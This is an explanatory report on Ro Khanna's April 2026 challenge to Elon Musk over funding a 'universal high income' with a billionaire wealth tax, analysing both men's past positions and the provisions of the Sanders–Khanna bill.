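# Ro Khanna's challenge to Elon Musk over a billionaire tax and universal high income

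## What Musk and Khanna said on 17 April 2026

On 17 April 2026, Elon Musk, the world's richest person, posted on X that the US government should send out checks for a "universal high income" to deal with unemployment caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from California, replied by asking whether Musk would pay a billionaire tax to fund the checks. The exchange drew on two older disputes: how people should live if machines take over much of their paid work, and whether governments should tax very large fortunes directly, as well as their owners' income.

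### The two posts

Musk posted first, "shortly after midnight Friday morning" according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, which doesn't give a time zone. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist dates the post to Thursday 16 April, probably because he was writing from New Orleans, where clocks run an hour behind the East Coast.

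Musk claimed that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". If a government adds to the money supply (mostly cash and bank deposits) without an increase in goods, people bid against each other for the same goods and prices rise. Musk wrote that AI and robots would raise output by much more than the money supply grew, and he therefore expected no inflation. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* explains that, on that reasoning, falling prices become the bigger risk.

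Musk named no amount or starting date, but International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) called the post his most explicit endorsement yet of paying universal high income through federal checks. It reported more than 11 million views. The Washington Times (2026), in an AI-assisted article, later reported more than 32 million views and 126,000 likes within hours. Musk also pinned the post to his profile. Neither outlet mentioned Khanna's reply.

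Khanna replied the same Friday, and the progressive news site Common Dreams printed his reply in full. He asked whether, "in that case", Musk was "willing to pay a modest trillionaire and billionaire tax" to fund "checks to working families". He suggested they "start with the modest $3000 check" that he and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had proposed "for families under $150,000".

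Khanna was referring to a bill he and Sanders had proposed in March, which would tax billionaires' wealth at 5% a year. His wording slightly understated what the bill offers. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (Sanders and Khanna, 2026), the $3,000 would go to each person in a household making $150,000 or less, so a family of four would receive $12,000.

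When the word "trillionaire" came up in April, nobody was one yet. Musk became the first on 12 June, when his rocket company SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*).

### Who was asking whom

Khanna's district is home to much of the industry he was proposing to tax. A biography on a US Senate website, *Rep. Ro Khanna*, places it in the heart of Silicon Valley, and Khanna has said that companies within a fifty-mile radius have a stock-market value of $18 trillion, nearly a third of the US total. Common Dreams quoted him as arguing that if he can stand up for a billionaire tax there, it is "not a hard position" for the rest of Congress.

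Musk was predicting unemployment from products his own companies were building. Tesla was developing Optimus, a humanoid robot meant for factory and household work. xAI, his AI company, had merged into SpaceX in February in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion. Frank and Kolodny's *Elon Musk wants to be a trillionaire* reported that SpaceX then made up nearly two-thirds of his wealth. If AI and robots replaced human labour on the scale he expected, Musk stood to gain a great deal as an owner.

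### Basic income and high income

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whatever their income or savings, with no work requirement. Someone who takes a job therefore keeps the whole payment on top of their earnings, although the earnings are normally taxable. Widerquist describes the effect as raising the lowest possible income from zero to some higher level.

Universal high income (UHI) is Musk's name for a universal payment large enough for a comfortable life. According to Fox Business, universal basic income (UBI) covers basic needs while people keep working, whereas many who promote UHI expect that people will no longer need to work. Widerquist regards the new name as little more than rebranding. He accepts that the two differ if "basic" refers to basic needs. But if it refers to a base that people can add to with other earnings, he argues, then a high income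 paid to everyone is a generous UBI, and UBI advocates have wanted the highest sustainable level for decades.

The size of the payment matters more than its label because the cost depends on it. Widerquist cites his own work with Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar, which estimates that a UBI just large enough to eliminate official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP. Musk had something far larger in mind. When users asked how everyone could afford luxuries, he answered that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026).

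Khanna's $3,000 check fits neither definition, because it is a modest one-time payment and households above the $150,000 line get nothing. Khanna presented it only as a place to start, but he was responding to a proposal for a permanent income for everyone. Agreeing to the check would not have committed either man to a universal high income.

### Taxing wealth and taxing income

A person's net worth is the value of everything they own minus everything they owe. Musk's consists mainly of shares. "It just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built," he said in June, in remarks quoted by Rogelberg, adding that the money was not sitting in a bank account. His net worth therefore changes with share prices, which have to be estimated for companies not yet on the stock market. Forbes put it at $839 billion in March, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk worth $839b in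 new Forbes list* (2026). Bloomberg's estimate in early April was $636 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk's Net Worth Rises $16 Billion As SpaceX Heads Toward IPO* (2026).

Most of the growth in such a fortune is not subject to income tax, which applies to wages, dividends and the profit from selling shares. If shares rise in value and the owner keeps them, the gain is "unrealised" and no income tax is due. A wealth tax is charged each year on net worth, whether or not the owner has sold anything. Khanna uses "billionaire tax" to mean a wealth tax that applies only to people worth more than $1 billion.

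If someone's shares rise from $10 billion to $12 billion in a year, and they sell none and receive no dividends, they owe no income tax on the $2 billion gain. A 5% tax on their year-end net worth would cost them $600 million. Property tax on a house works in much the same way, since the owner owes it every year without selling. In a Common Dreams essay, Khanna stressed that the tax would fall on everything a billionaire owns, including shares, businesses and property, and not on income.

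Musk paid $455 million in income tax between 2014 and 2018, according to tax records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained and Fortune (2021) cited. Sanders and Khanna calculate that their 5% wealth tax would cost him $42 billion in one year, based on a net worth of $833 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of tax, because his fortune was far smaller in the earlier period. The amount he owed would also depend heavily on whose valuation the government accepted. He would owe about $32 billion under Bloomberg's estimate of his net worth.

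Few American taxes work this way. Axios' *The political peril of California's billionaire tax* (2026) points out that even the "millionaire's tax" in Massachusetts applies to actual income, not paper wealth. An owner whose fortune is all in shares may have to sell some or borrow against them to pay the tax. Discussing a similar tax in California, Khanna told Axios in January that he supported workarounds for start-up founders whose shares are hard to sell, but he had not settled the details.

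### The argument in Khanna's question

Khanna packed an argument into two sentences and left part of it unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. AI will put many people out of work, and federal checks are the best way to support them.
2. Somebody has to pay for the checks.
3. The people who gain most from AI should pay, and they are largely billionaires.
4. A billionaire who supports the checks should therefore accept a tax on billionaires.

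Musk made the claim about unemployment, and Khanna adopted it as a premise with the words "in that case". Many people reject it. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that three centuries of labour-saving machines have not reduced the total number of jobs, and that unconditional cash would itself lead people to work less. Khanna's question was aimed at someone who already wanted the checks, so a reader who agrees with the magazine has no need to answer it.

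Khanna did not mention in his post who profits from AI, but Common Dreams read him as saying that tech billionaires growing richer from AI should cover at least part of the cost. That reading is fair given what he had said three days earlier at a roundtable with Sanders and the author Naomi Klein. He said there that workers' wages fell for 60 years during the Industrial Revolution "even as Britain became wealthy", and asked whether a few billionaires would make the decisions about AI. The usual case for a universal income, as Reason summarises it, is similar: automation makes the economy richer and the average person poorer, so the government redistributes some of the gains.

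But AI's winners and billionaires are different groups, even if they overlap. Most of the other people near the top of Bloomberg's list had lost money so far in 2026, which 24/7 Wall St. attributed mainly to investors' doubts about big technology companies' spending on AI. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that "we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses". A billionaire tax would apply the same rate to a fortune made in retail as to one made in robots, and would take nothing from an AI founder worth $900 million. Someone could want AI's winners to fund the checks and still prefer a tax on AI companies' profits or sales. Musk could therefore have supported the checks but opposed this tax without contradicting himself.

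Musk had a simpler answer, though, because he had already denied that anybody needs to pay for the checks. His sentence about the money supply makes little sense if taxes fund them, since a tax moves money between accounts without changing the total. He was assuming that the government would create the money. In a video clip that circulated on X the same day, he said, "We're basically just issuing money to people". QOSHE's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation* (2026), a copy of an International Business Times story, gives the rest of his reasoning, in which the price level depends on the ratio of output to money. If the money supply grew by 10% while output grew by 30%, and people spent money at the same pace as before, prices would fall by about 15%. In another remark, which the free-market Mises Institute quotes, Musk spoke of a government that would "create money in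 the database".

On Musk's account, the robots' output covers the checks and a tax on him would be irrelevant, so the question did not expose an inconsistency. Khanna raised the cost, which Musk's proposal had left out, and Khanna's case then depends on whether Musk is right about inflation. Widerquist, who wants a high UBI, thinks Musk's prediction is possible but too hopeful to rely on year after year. He expects that taxes on wealthier people will be needed to hold down total spending.

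Timing also favours Khanna. Musk's forecast concerns an economy transformed by robots, but Khanna proposed starting with a $3,000 check in the first year of the tax, before most of that output could exist. It was therefore reasonable to ask "who pays?" for that check. The Mises Institute, which opposes wealth taxes, similarly found Musk's reasoning doubtful if the government issues the checks during the next ten years, before the economy reaches abundance.

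### Whether Musk answered

No direct answer from Musk to Khanna appears in the following week's reports, which include the Common Dreams article on the exchange, eWeek's account of 20 April, and Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires' UBI support* (2026), published on 24 April. The eWeek account does include Musk's reply about penthouses. Sanders also posted much the same question to Musk, according to Cryptonewz's *Bernie Sanders Questions Elon Musk on Universal High Income*. The lack of a reported answer is weak evidence of what Musk thought of Khanna's reply, because the original post had tens of millions of views and he may never have read the reply.

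Musk had already given his general opinion of such taxes in 2023, when he wrote that taxing every American billionaire at 100% "barely makes a dent in the national debt". A month before the exchange, *Musk says taxing every billionaire at 100% would barely make a dent* (Gioino, 2026) discussed that remark alongside the Sanders–Khanna bill. But the remark was about paying off the debt, not funding the checks Khanna had asked about.

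## What each side had argued before the exchange

Musk first predicted in 2016 that automation would leave many people living on something other than wages. Khanna dates his own support for a wealth tax to the same year. By April 2026, Musk's forecast had grown from a basic income to a limitless one, but he had said little about how people would receive the income.

### From basic income to high income

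In November 2016 Musk told CNBC that there was "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income "or something like that" because of automation. Morris (2016), in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, took him to mean that displaced workers would need permanent help on a broad scale. Musk was making a forecast and didn't say whether he welcomed it.

Musk argued for direct cash payments in July 2020, when Congress was negotiating a second round of pandemic relief. He opposed another package because he expected it to be full of favours for special interests, and wrote that any stimulus should consist of "direct payments to consumers". According to Republic World (2020), he also posted that he supported universal basic income because people given money can decide for themselves what meets their needs, while legislation is a "blunt tool". He didn't mention AI in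 these posts. Democrats on the House committee that writes tax law replied, "Thanks, billionaire. Your opinion is noted." The Washington Times (2020) reported the reply and recalled that Musk had credited a $465 million federal loan with getting Tesla through the Great Recession.

Musk introduced the phrase "universal high income" on 2 November 2023, in a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, during the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'*, reported Musk's prediction that AI would be able to do everything and people would work only if they wanted to. Musk said, "Not a universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." An opinion piece in Data Center Dynamics complained that he gave no idea how such a world would come about. He repeated the phrase in 2024 at Viva Technology,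 a conference in Paris.

In late 2025 Musk went further, telling one podcast that working would be optional in less than 20 years, "like a hobby", and another that "money disappears as a concept". He made this conditional on AI and robotics continuing to improve. Fortune (2025) traced his vision to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a society without money or traditional jobs.

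In December the investor Ray Dalio announced a gift to a programme of savings accounts for American children, and mentioned that the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife had pledged $6.25 billion. Musk called the Dells' pledge "a nice gesture" but wrote that there would be no poverty in the future "and so no need to save money". He was now giving people advice based on his forecast, and anyone who stopped saving because of it would be badly off if the abundance came late.

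### How the income would reach people

Sanders answered the same month with a sarcastic video, quoted by Common Dreams. He said he was delighted by the news of a coming utopia and had "just a couple of questions". He asked when young people would get the free housing if they can't find entry-level jobs, when manufacturing workers would get free health care if robots replace them, and how a young nurse was supposed to feed her children once her job was gone.

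Sanders then turned to Musk's politics. Musk had spent more than $270 million helping to elect Donald Trump, who Sanders said was taking health coverage from 15 million people and cutting food assistance. A universal income needs a government willing to pay it, so that record is relevant to whether a government Musk supported would share the abundance from robots, though not to whether robots will produce it.

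In January 2026, Musk appeared on a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the investor Dave Blundin. Diamandis, who shares much of Musk's optimism, asked him how universal high income works. "It's a good question," Musk replied, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), and he later added, "it's not like I got this all figured out". His best guess was that prices would drop as production became more efficient. He also expected output to grow faster than the money supply, which would lead governments to push for faster growth in the money supply.

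Falling prices only partly answer Sanders. They raise the living standard of anyone with an income, but a nurse with no wage or savings can't buy food even at half price. Diamandis raised this problem, saying that companies' profits would soar as labour costs fell towards nothing, but somebody would still need the money to buy their products. He asked whether the government would tax those profits and redistribute them. Musk responded with what he called a "side recommendation", that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement because it wouldn't matter in 10 or 20 years, and the conversation moved on.

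Three months before Khanna's challenge, a friendly interviewer had asked Musk a very similar question, and Musk had passed over it. Earlier in that conversation, Diamandis had suggested that universal high income "is not about taxation and redistribution". Musk began to agree but broke off, so the transcript is weak evidence of a settled view.

Musk was more definite about the years before AI made goods nearly free. He said AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs, and that inertia was the main thing holding companies back. He expected competition to end that, because firms run entirely by AI would "demolish" the others. He predicted "radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity simultaneously". On that forecast, many people would lose their pay well before prices fell that far, which was what worried Sanders.

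Musk's April post proposed providing universal high income through federal checks. Widerquist thought Musk was making "very much the same brief comment he made last time", which is true of the prediction about jobs and abundance, but the method of payment was new. Musk had backed government cash in 2020 as a pandemic measure, and in January he had described universal high income mainly as a fall in prices. Unlike a fall in prices, checks also require a budget, a payment schedule and a decision by Congress. Once Musk had named the federal government as the payer, it was natural to ask where it would get the money.

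### Musk on taxing billionaires

Musk made his fullest public argument against a billionaire tax in October 2021, when Senate Democrats proposed one to help fund President Joe Biden's social spending. Mellor (2021), in *Elon Musk to Congress*, described a plan aimed at about 700 taxpayers with more than $100 million in annual income or $1 billion in assets. They would have paid 23.8% each year on their unrealised gains from tradable assets such as shares.

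The 2021 plan would have taxed gains, while the Sanders–Khanna tax is on net worth. If an owner's shares rose from $10 billion to $12 billion, the 2021 plan would have taken 23.8% of the $2 billion gain, or $476 million, and a 5% wealth tax would take $600 million. If the shares then stayed flat for a year, the 2021 plan would have taken nothing and the wealth tax would take about $600 million again, so someone who objected to the 2021 plan would have more to object to in 2026.

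Musk's main objection was that taxing all billionaires at 100% would make only "a small dent" in the national debt, which he put at about $28.9 trillion, or $229,000 per taxpayer. He wrote that the rest would have to come from the general public. "Spending is the real problem," he added. He also warned that governments "run out of other people's money and then they come for you", and said he planned to use his own money to get humanity to Mars. The billionaire tax plan failed after Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote the Democrats needed in an evenly divided Senate, said he disliked the idea of "targeting different people".

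A few days later Musk asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, since critics were describing unrealised gains as a way of avoiding tax. Most said yes. He sold about $16 billion worth by the end of the year, and wrote in December that he would pay more than $11 billion in tax for 2021. That is about 24 times the income tax he paid from 2014 to 2018, and about a quarter of what Sanders and Khanna calculate their tax would cost him in one year. Much of the bill came from stock options that Tesla had granted him in 2012 and that would have expired in August 2022. US law treats the profit from exercising such options as taxable pay, so he faced most of that tax within a year whatever the result of the poll.

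Musk paid a very large sum in tax under the existing rules, and people who say that he pays no tax are wrong about 2021. But he paid it when he turned options and shares into income, largely at a time he chose, and a wealth tax would remove that choice.

### Would a 100% tax dent the debt?

Musk returned to the national debt in 2023, when he wrote that a 100% tax on every American billionaire "barely makes a dent" and that the government would end up taxing everyone to pay the debt. According to figures that Gioino collected in March 2026, the debt was close to $39 trillion, and Sanders and Khanna counted 938 American billionaires with a combined net worth of $8.2 trillion. Taking everything the billionaires owned would cover about 21% of the debt.

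A fifth is more than a dent, but Musk was right about the larger point. The debt had grown by more than $11 trillion in five years, so the whole $8.2 trillion would undo less than four years of that growth. The government could do this only once, and it would collect less than $8.2 trillion, because most of the wealth is in shares and businesses, and selling them all at once would drive their prices down.

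Gioino argues that a billionaire tax would not solve the national debt but could still move significant sums to working families. By her account, about 74% of Americans live in households that would qualify for the $3,000 checks. With a population of roughly 340 million, the checks would cost about $750 billion, or 9% of the billionaires' $8.2 trillion in wealth. A 5% tax would raise $410 billion a year before any avoidance or evasion, so on these figures it would take almost two years to cover the checks. This shortfall is a problem for Khanna's plan regardless of the size of the national debt.

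Musk's arithmetic is a bigger problem for his own idea of a universal high income. Dividing billionaires' $8.2 trillion among all 340 million Americans would give each person about $24,000, once. Existing fortunes therefore could not fund a permanent high income for everyone at any tax rate. The money would have to come from a much larger economy, which Musk expects.

By late 2025 Musk was also counting on growth from AI and robotics to deal with the national debt. Fortune (2025) reported that he called them "the only thing that can solve the debt situation", though he thought the extra output would probably cause "significant deflation". In January he said that without AI and robots the country would go bankrupt. Deflation would make the debt harder to repay, because the government owes a fixed number of dollars and each would be worth more goods. Higher output would ease the debt only if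 it also raised the number of dollars the government collects in tax, or if the government created the money to repay it.

### Khanna's path to the billionaire tax

Khanna entered Congress in 2017 and first focused on wages. That year he and Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio proposed expanding the earned income tax credit, a federal payment that tops up low-paid workers' earnings, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over ten years. In 2018 he and Sanders introduced the Stop BEZOS Act, named after the founder of Amazon, which would have charged large employers for the food stamps, Medicaid and other federal benefits their workers received. Neither bill passed. In his 2022 book *Dignity in a Digital Age*, Khanna argued for bringing technology jobs to places the industry had bypassed.

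All of these proposals assumed that people would have jobs. The tax credit pays nothing to someone with no earnings, and a charge on employers doesn't help people without jobs. If AI removes jobs on the scale Musk predicts, the proposals would no longer help the people who need them most. The $3,000 payment doesn't depend on a job, so it was a real change in Khanna's approach, even if he still talked mainly about workers. Common Dreams quoted him as saying at the roundtable, three days before the exchange, that he wanted technology to "enhance workers". Sanders said more bluntly at the same event that Musk wanted to produce a million robots a year, and that a robot was there "to replace a union worker".

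Khanna says he has "supported a modest wealth tax since the day I ran in 2016". The position began to hurt him politically in late December 2025, when he defended a proposed one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires, payable over five years. The New York Times had just reported that the investor Peter Thiel and the Google co-founder Larry Page were threatening to reduce their ties to the state. Khanna echoed Franklin Roosevelt's sarcastic remark, "I will miss them very much", about rich opponents who threatened to leave.

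Some of Khanna's donors were furious. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who had given to his 2024 campaign, wrote that Khanna had alienated "every moderate I know who has supported him, including myself". Garry Tan, a former donor who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied that it was "time to primary him". Common Dreams noted that no primary challenger had come within 30 points of Khanna since 2018.

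Khanna replied that thousands of people do the fundamental work in technology, often with public money. He said it "defies common sense and economic theory" that founders would give up the chance of making billions because of "a 1-2% tax on their staggering wealth". He also thought that political dysfunction and social unrest would hold back American innovation more than a tax would.

Khanna described the California tax as about 1% a year, which is what it came to when spread over five years. Less than three months later, he and Sanders proposed a tax of 5% every year. If a founder's shares grow by 7% a year, a 1% tax leaves growth of about 6%, but a 5% tax leaves less than 2%. Founders might still start companies at the higher rate, because the tax begins only at $1 billion, but Khanna's defence of a 1–2% tax doesn't show that they would.

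According to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaire Tax Backlash Fuels Primary Challenge to Khanna* (2026), the tech entrepreneur Ethan Agarwal planned to run against Khanna in the June primary and was counting on money from executives such as Tan and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. Tan's spokesperson confirmed that Tan was donating. Bloomberg Government called the bid a long shot because Khanna had nearly $15.5 million in campaign funds. By the time Khanna put his question to Musk in April, he had already taken on wealthy people in his own district over the same kind of tax and had drawn a primary opponent as a result.

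### Did British wages fall for 60 years?

At the roundtable, Khanna claimed that workers' wages fell for 60 years during the Industrial Revolution while Britain grew wealthy, and he used this as a historical precedent for his view of AI. Economic historians have argued for generations about real wages in that period, meaning what workers' pay could buy after accounting for changes in prices.

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). Feinstein built new series for earnings and the cost of living, then adjusted them for unemployment, family size and the costs of moving to cities. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, a dismal result for seventy years of industrialisation.

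Robert Allen used Feinstein's wage data in *Engels' Pause* (2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Khanna's figure of 60 years probably comes from this period. For most of it, the gains from new technology went largely to the owners of capital, and the rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker.

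Other historians think workers did better. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, though Feinstein's later work was partly a rebuttal. Gregory Clark (2005), using building workers' pay and a different price index, also found larger gains than Feinstein. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) studied men hired by the year and found that incomes had begun growing much earlier, partly because people worked more days. Allen has defended Feinstein's figures against Clark's, and the dispute over prices continues.

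Khanna therefore overstated the case, since none of these series shows average real wages falling for 60 years. "Wages barely rose for 60 years" would be a fair summary of Feinstein and Allen, though not of their critics. Wages did collapse in some trades, such as handloom weaving, where workers competed directly with the new power looms and earnings fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century. Rapid population growth and the wars with France, which raised food prices, also contributed to the general stagnation, alongside machines.

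The corrected version still supports Khanna's main point, since a country can grow much richer for decades while most workers gain little. But in Allen's model, high profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages, which suggests that a heavy tax on owners might have delayed the recovery. This assumes that British industry relied on its owners' savings. Today's AI companies can also raise money from pension funds and foreign investors, so a tax on American billionaires might reduce investment by less than Allen's model implies.

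## The Sanders–Khanna bill of March 2026

The $3,000 check that Khanna suggested to Musk comes from the *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (2026), which would spend more than three times as much on other things as on the checks. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 2 March as S. 3956, and Khanna introduced the House version, H.R. 7767, a day later. The House version matters because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start there, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) explains.

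### How the tax would work

Under the bill, anyone worth more than $1 billion on 31 December would owe 5% of their net worth for that year. The tax would cover all kinds of property, anywhere in the world. Spouses would count as one taxpayer, so a married couple with $600 million each would owe $60 million, while an unmarried couple with the same fortunes would owe nothing. Property owned by children under 18 would count as their parents'. The $1 billion threshold would rise with inflation after 2026.

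Under the 2026 bill's text, once a fortune passes $1 billion, the tax applies to all of it, including the first billion. InvestmentNews' *Bernie Sanders' latest billionaire tax proposal faces familiar questions* (2026) described a tax on assets "above $1 billion", which would be the more usual design. Sanders's own 2019 plan taxed each slice of wealth at its own rate, starting at 1% on wealth over $32 million.

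Someone worth $999 million would therefore owe nothing, while someone worth $1.001 billion would owe just over $50 million, leaving about $951 million. A person would need about $1.053 billion to have $1 billion left after the tax. In *Democratic Senators Propose Harmful New Taxes on Wealth and the Wealthy*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, Wilford (2026) calls this an "extreme tax cliff". In *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders' Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, Watson and Durante expect people worth about $1 billion to keep their reported wealth just below that amount. This would often be easy, as a person worth $1.02 billion in December could avoid a $51 million bill by giving $20 million to charity before the end of the month.

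Exempting the first billion would remove the cliff, but it would also cut every payer's bill by $50 million a year. For the 938 billionaires the sponsors count, the cut would total about $47 billion, or 11% of what the tax would raise before any avoidance or evasion.

The cliff hardly matters to Musk, because an exemption would take only $50 million off the $42 billion that Sanders and Khanna calculate he would owe on $833 billion. His total cost could be higher, because he could not deduct the wealth tax from his income tax. If he sold shares that had cost him almost nothing, he would owe federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain, and would have to sell about $55 billion worth to have $42 billion left. The wealth tax would be due with his income tax return the following spring. The tax part of the bill has no instalment plan or deferral, although Khanna had supported workarounds for some founders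 in January.

Khanna described the tax as "a modest amount" in *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). Saez and Zucman (2026), the University of California, Berkeley economists who estimated its revenue for the sponsors, expect it to have a large effect. They calculate that the average fortune among roughly the 400 richest Americans grew by 6.5% a year after inflation between 1982 and 2025, while average family income grew by 1.2%. A 5% tax would slow the growth of those fortunes to about 1.2% as well. After 15 years, a billionaire would have 46% of what they would have had without the tax. Saez and Zucman consider this a benefit because they want to reduce billionaires' power as well as raise money.

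Critics such as Watson and Durante object that a 5% tax takes the whole return on an asset that earns 5% a year. Wilford gives the example of a $100 investment that grows to $107. The wealth tax takes $5.35, and if the owner then sells, federal capital gains tax takes another $1.67. Together, the two taxes slightly exceed the $7 gain. An investment that grows by 50% would lose about 39% of its gain to the two taxes, so the burden is heaviest on safe, steady investments. Wilford's example assumes that the owner sells after a year, but many billionaires keep their shares for decades. In a year without a sale, the wealth tax alone would take about 76% of a 7% return.

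### Valuing and finding the assets

Listed shares have a market price, but private companies, land and art often don't. Until SpaceX listed its shares in June, the government would have had to estimate much of Musk's tax.

The bill leaves the valuation rules to the Treasury, which could adapt the ones it uses for the estate tax, a tax on wealth at death. For an asset without a clear value, the Treasury could let the owner take the last clear value and add the average growth of similar assets, but not two years in a row. If investors last priced a private company at $10 billion and similar companies then rose by 8%, its owner could report a value of $10.8 billion.

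Wilford cites Michael Jackson's estate as a warning about valuation. Jackson's heirs valued the rights to his name and likeness at $2,105, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put them at $434 million, and a judge settled on $4 million after a 12-year dispute. An estate is valued once, but a billionaire's wealth would have to be valued every year. Celebrity image rights are an extreme case, though, and most shares in large companies are much easier to price.

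The Treasury would build a registry of the taxpayers' assets, including shares, digital assets, private businesses and US property. Banks, brokers and retirement plans would have to report the value of accounts. This requirement is not limited to billionaires' accounts, so the Treasury would decide by regulation how many other people's accounts it covered.

The IRS would have to audit at least half of the people who owe the tax each year, or about 470 by the sponsors' count. It would receive 1% of the revenue for enforcement, which Saez and Zucman's estimate puts at $3.7 billion in the first year, or nearly $4 million per taxpayer. Wilford objects that the IRS would need staff and systems before the tax brought in any money. That is a fair criticism of the start-up period, but the budget would be generous afterwards. Saez and Zucman believe that audits on this scale could hold avoidance and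 evasion to 10%. Their estimate that the tax would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years relies partly on that assumption, and critics consider the estimate much too high.

Trusts and charities are harder to cover. The bill would count a trust's assets towards a person's net worth if the tax code already treats that person as the trust's owner. Other trusts would be taxed separately, each with its own $1 billion threshold, although the Treasury could combine trusts that someone had split up to avoid tax. Wilford notes that the bill has no rule for private foundations. Saez and Zucman have previously argued that a wealth tax should count foundations' assets as their donors' wealth, because otherwise billionaires could use foundations to avoid the tax.

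### Giving up citizenship

Americans who moved abroad would still owe the 5% tax on everything they owned. A billionaire who gave up citizenship would instead owe 60% of their net worth that year, or about $500 billion for Musk. Saez and Zucman therefore expect very few billionaires to leave.

A 60% charge costs about as much as 18 years of the annual tax, so someone who expected the tax to last for several decades might still consider leaving. But former citizens would still owe 5% a year on their US assets if these exceeded $1 billion. Under the estate tax rules the bill borrows, US assets include shares in American companies. To escape the tax, Musk would have to leave the country and sell most of what he owns.

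The tax and the 60% rate would apply only to calendar years that begin after the bill becomes law. A billionaire who renounced citizenship between the president's signature and 31 December would therefore escape the 60% charge and face only the existing exit tax on unrealised gains.

Wilford also objects on principle. He argued that the 40% exit charge in a rival wealth tax proposed by Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would violate a fundamental right to renounce citizenship. That argument would apply with more force to a 60% charge.

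### Who would get the $3,000

The bill calls its one-time $3,000 payment an affordability rebate. Sanders and Khanna reused section 6428B of the *Internal Revenue Code*, which Congress added in 2021 to pay $1,400 pandemic checks, and changed the amount and the dates. An adult would get $3,000, a married couple $6,000, and either would get another $3,000 for each dependent, including adult dependents such as an elderly parent. People who owe no income tax would still receive the full amount.

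The bill would keep the income limits from 2021, because its edits do not change subsection (d), which contains them. The sponsors say the money would go to everyone in "a household making $150,000 or less", but the limits apply to the adjusted gross income on a tax return (income after certain deductions), not to what a household earns. A single person's payment would start to shrink at $75,000 and reach zero at $80,000, the same range the IRS (2022) confirmed in its guidance on the earlier checks. The range is $112,500 to $120,000 for single parents who file as head of household and $150,000 to $160,000 for married couples who file together.

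| Who | Sponsors' description | Bill's text |
|---|---|---|
| Single person on $100,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Couple with two children on $140,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Couple with two children on $155,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Single parent with two children on $130,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Three single housemates on $60,000 each | $0 | $3,000 each |

The sponsors' description is accurate for most married couples but wrong for many single people. Khanna's phrase to Musk, "families under $150,000", suggests that he had couples in mind. The mismatch may be a drafting oversight. Congress could fix it by amending subsection (d), but that would also change the cost.

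Sanders and Khanna more than doubled the 2021 payment without widening the income range over which it shrinks. A couple with two children would lose $12,000 of rebate as their income rose from $150,000 to $160,000, leaving them $2,000 worse off even before tax on the extra earnings. In 2021 the same family lost $5,600 over that range, so a raise still left them better off.

The payment would also not reach "every man, woman and child" below the limits, because each person needs a Social Security number, with narrow exceptions for some military couples and adopted children. If only one spouse has a number, most couples would get $3,000 for the two adults instead of $6,000, and a child without a number would not increase the payment.

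People would not have to lose a job to qualify for the rebate, and none of the bill's eight titles deals with AI. A warehouse worker with a secure job paying $45,000 would get $3,000. An unmarried programmer earning $120,000 who lost her job to AI in December 2026 would get nothing, because her income for the year would still be too high. She would also get nothing if she lost it in January 2027, because the rebate covers only 2026. In his reply to Musk, Khanna presented the check as a first step towards supporting people who lose their jobs to AI, but he and Sanders had designed it to help with the cost of living.

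### When the checks would go out, and what they would cost

Fortune (2026) reported that revenue from the first year of the tax would pay for the checks, but under the bill's dates the checks would come well before the revenue. The rebate is a credit for the 2026 tax year. The Treasury would have to send advance payments "as rapidly as possible" and could send none after 31 December 2026. People who missed an advance payment could claim the credit on the tax return they file in early 2027.

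If Congress had passed the bill in 2026, the tax would have started in 2027. The government would have valued fortunes on 31 December 2027 and collected the first payments in spring 2028. It would therefore have had to borrow the money for the rebate checks, or find it elsewhere, for more than a year. Passing the bill later would mean changing the rebate's dates.

The sponsors put the cost of the checks at $959 billion. Saez and Zucman estimate that the tax would raise $368.5 billion in its first year. At that rate, the checks would use up about 2.6 years of revenue, which could not also pay for the rest of the bill.

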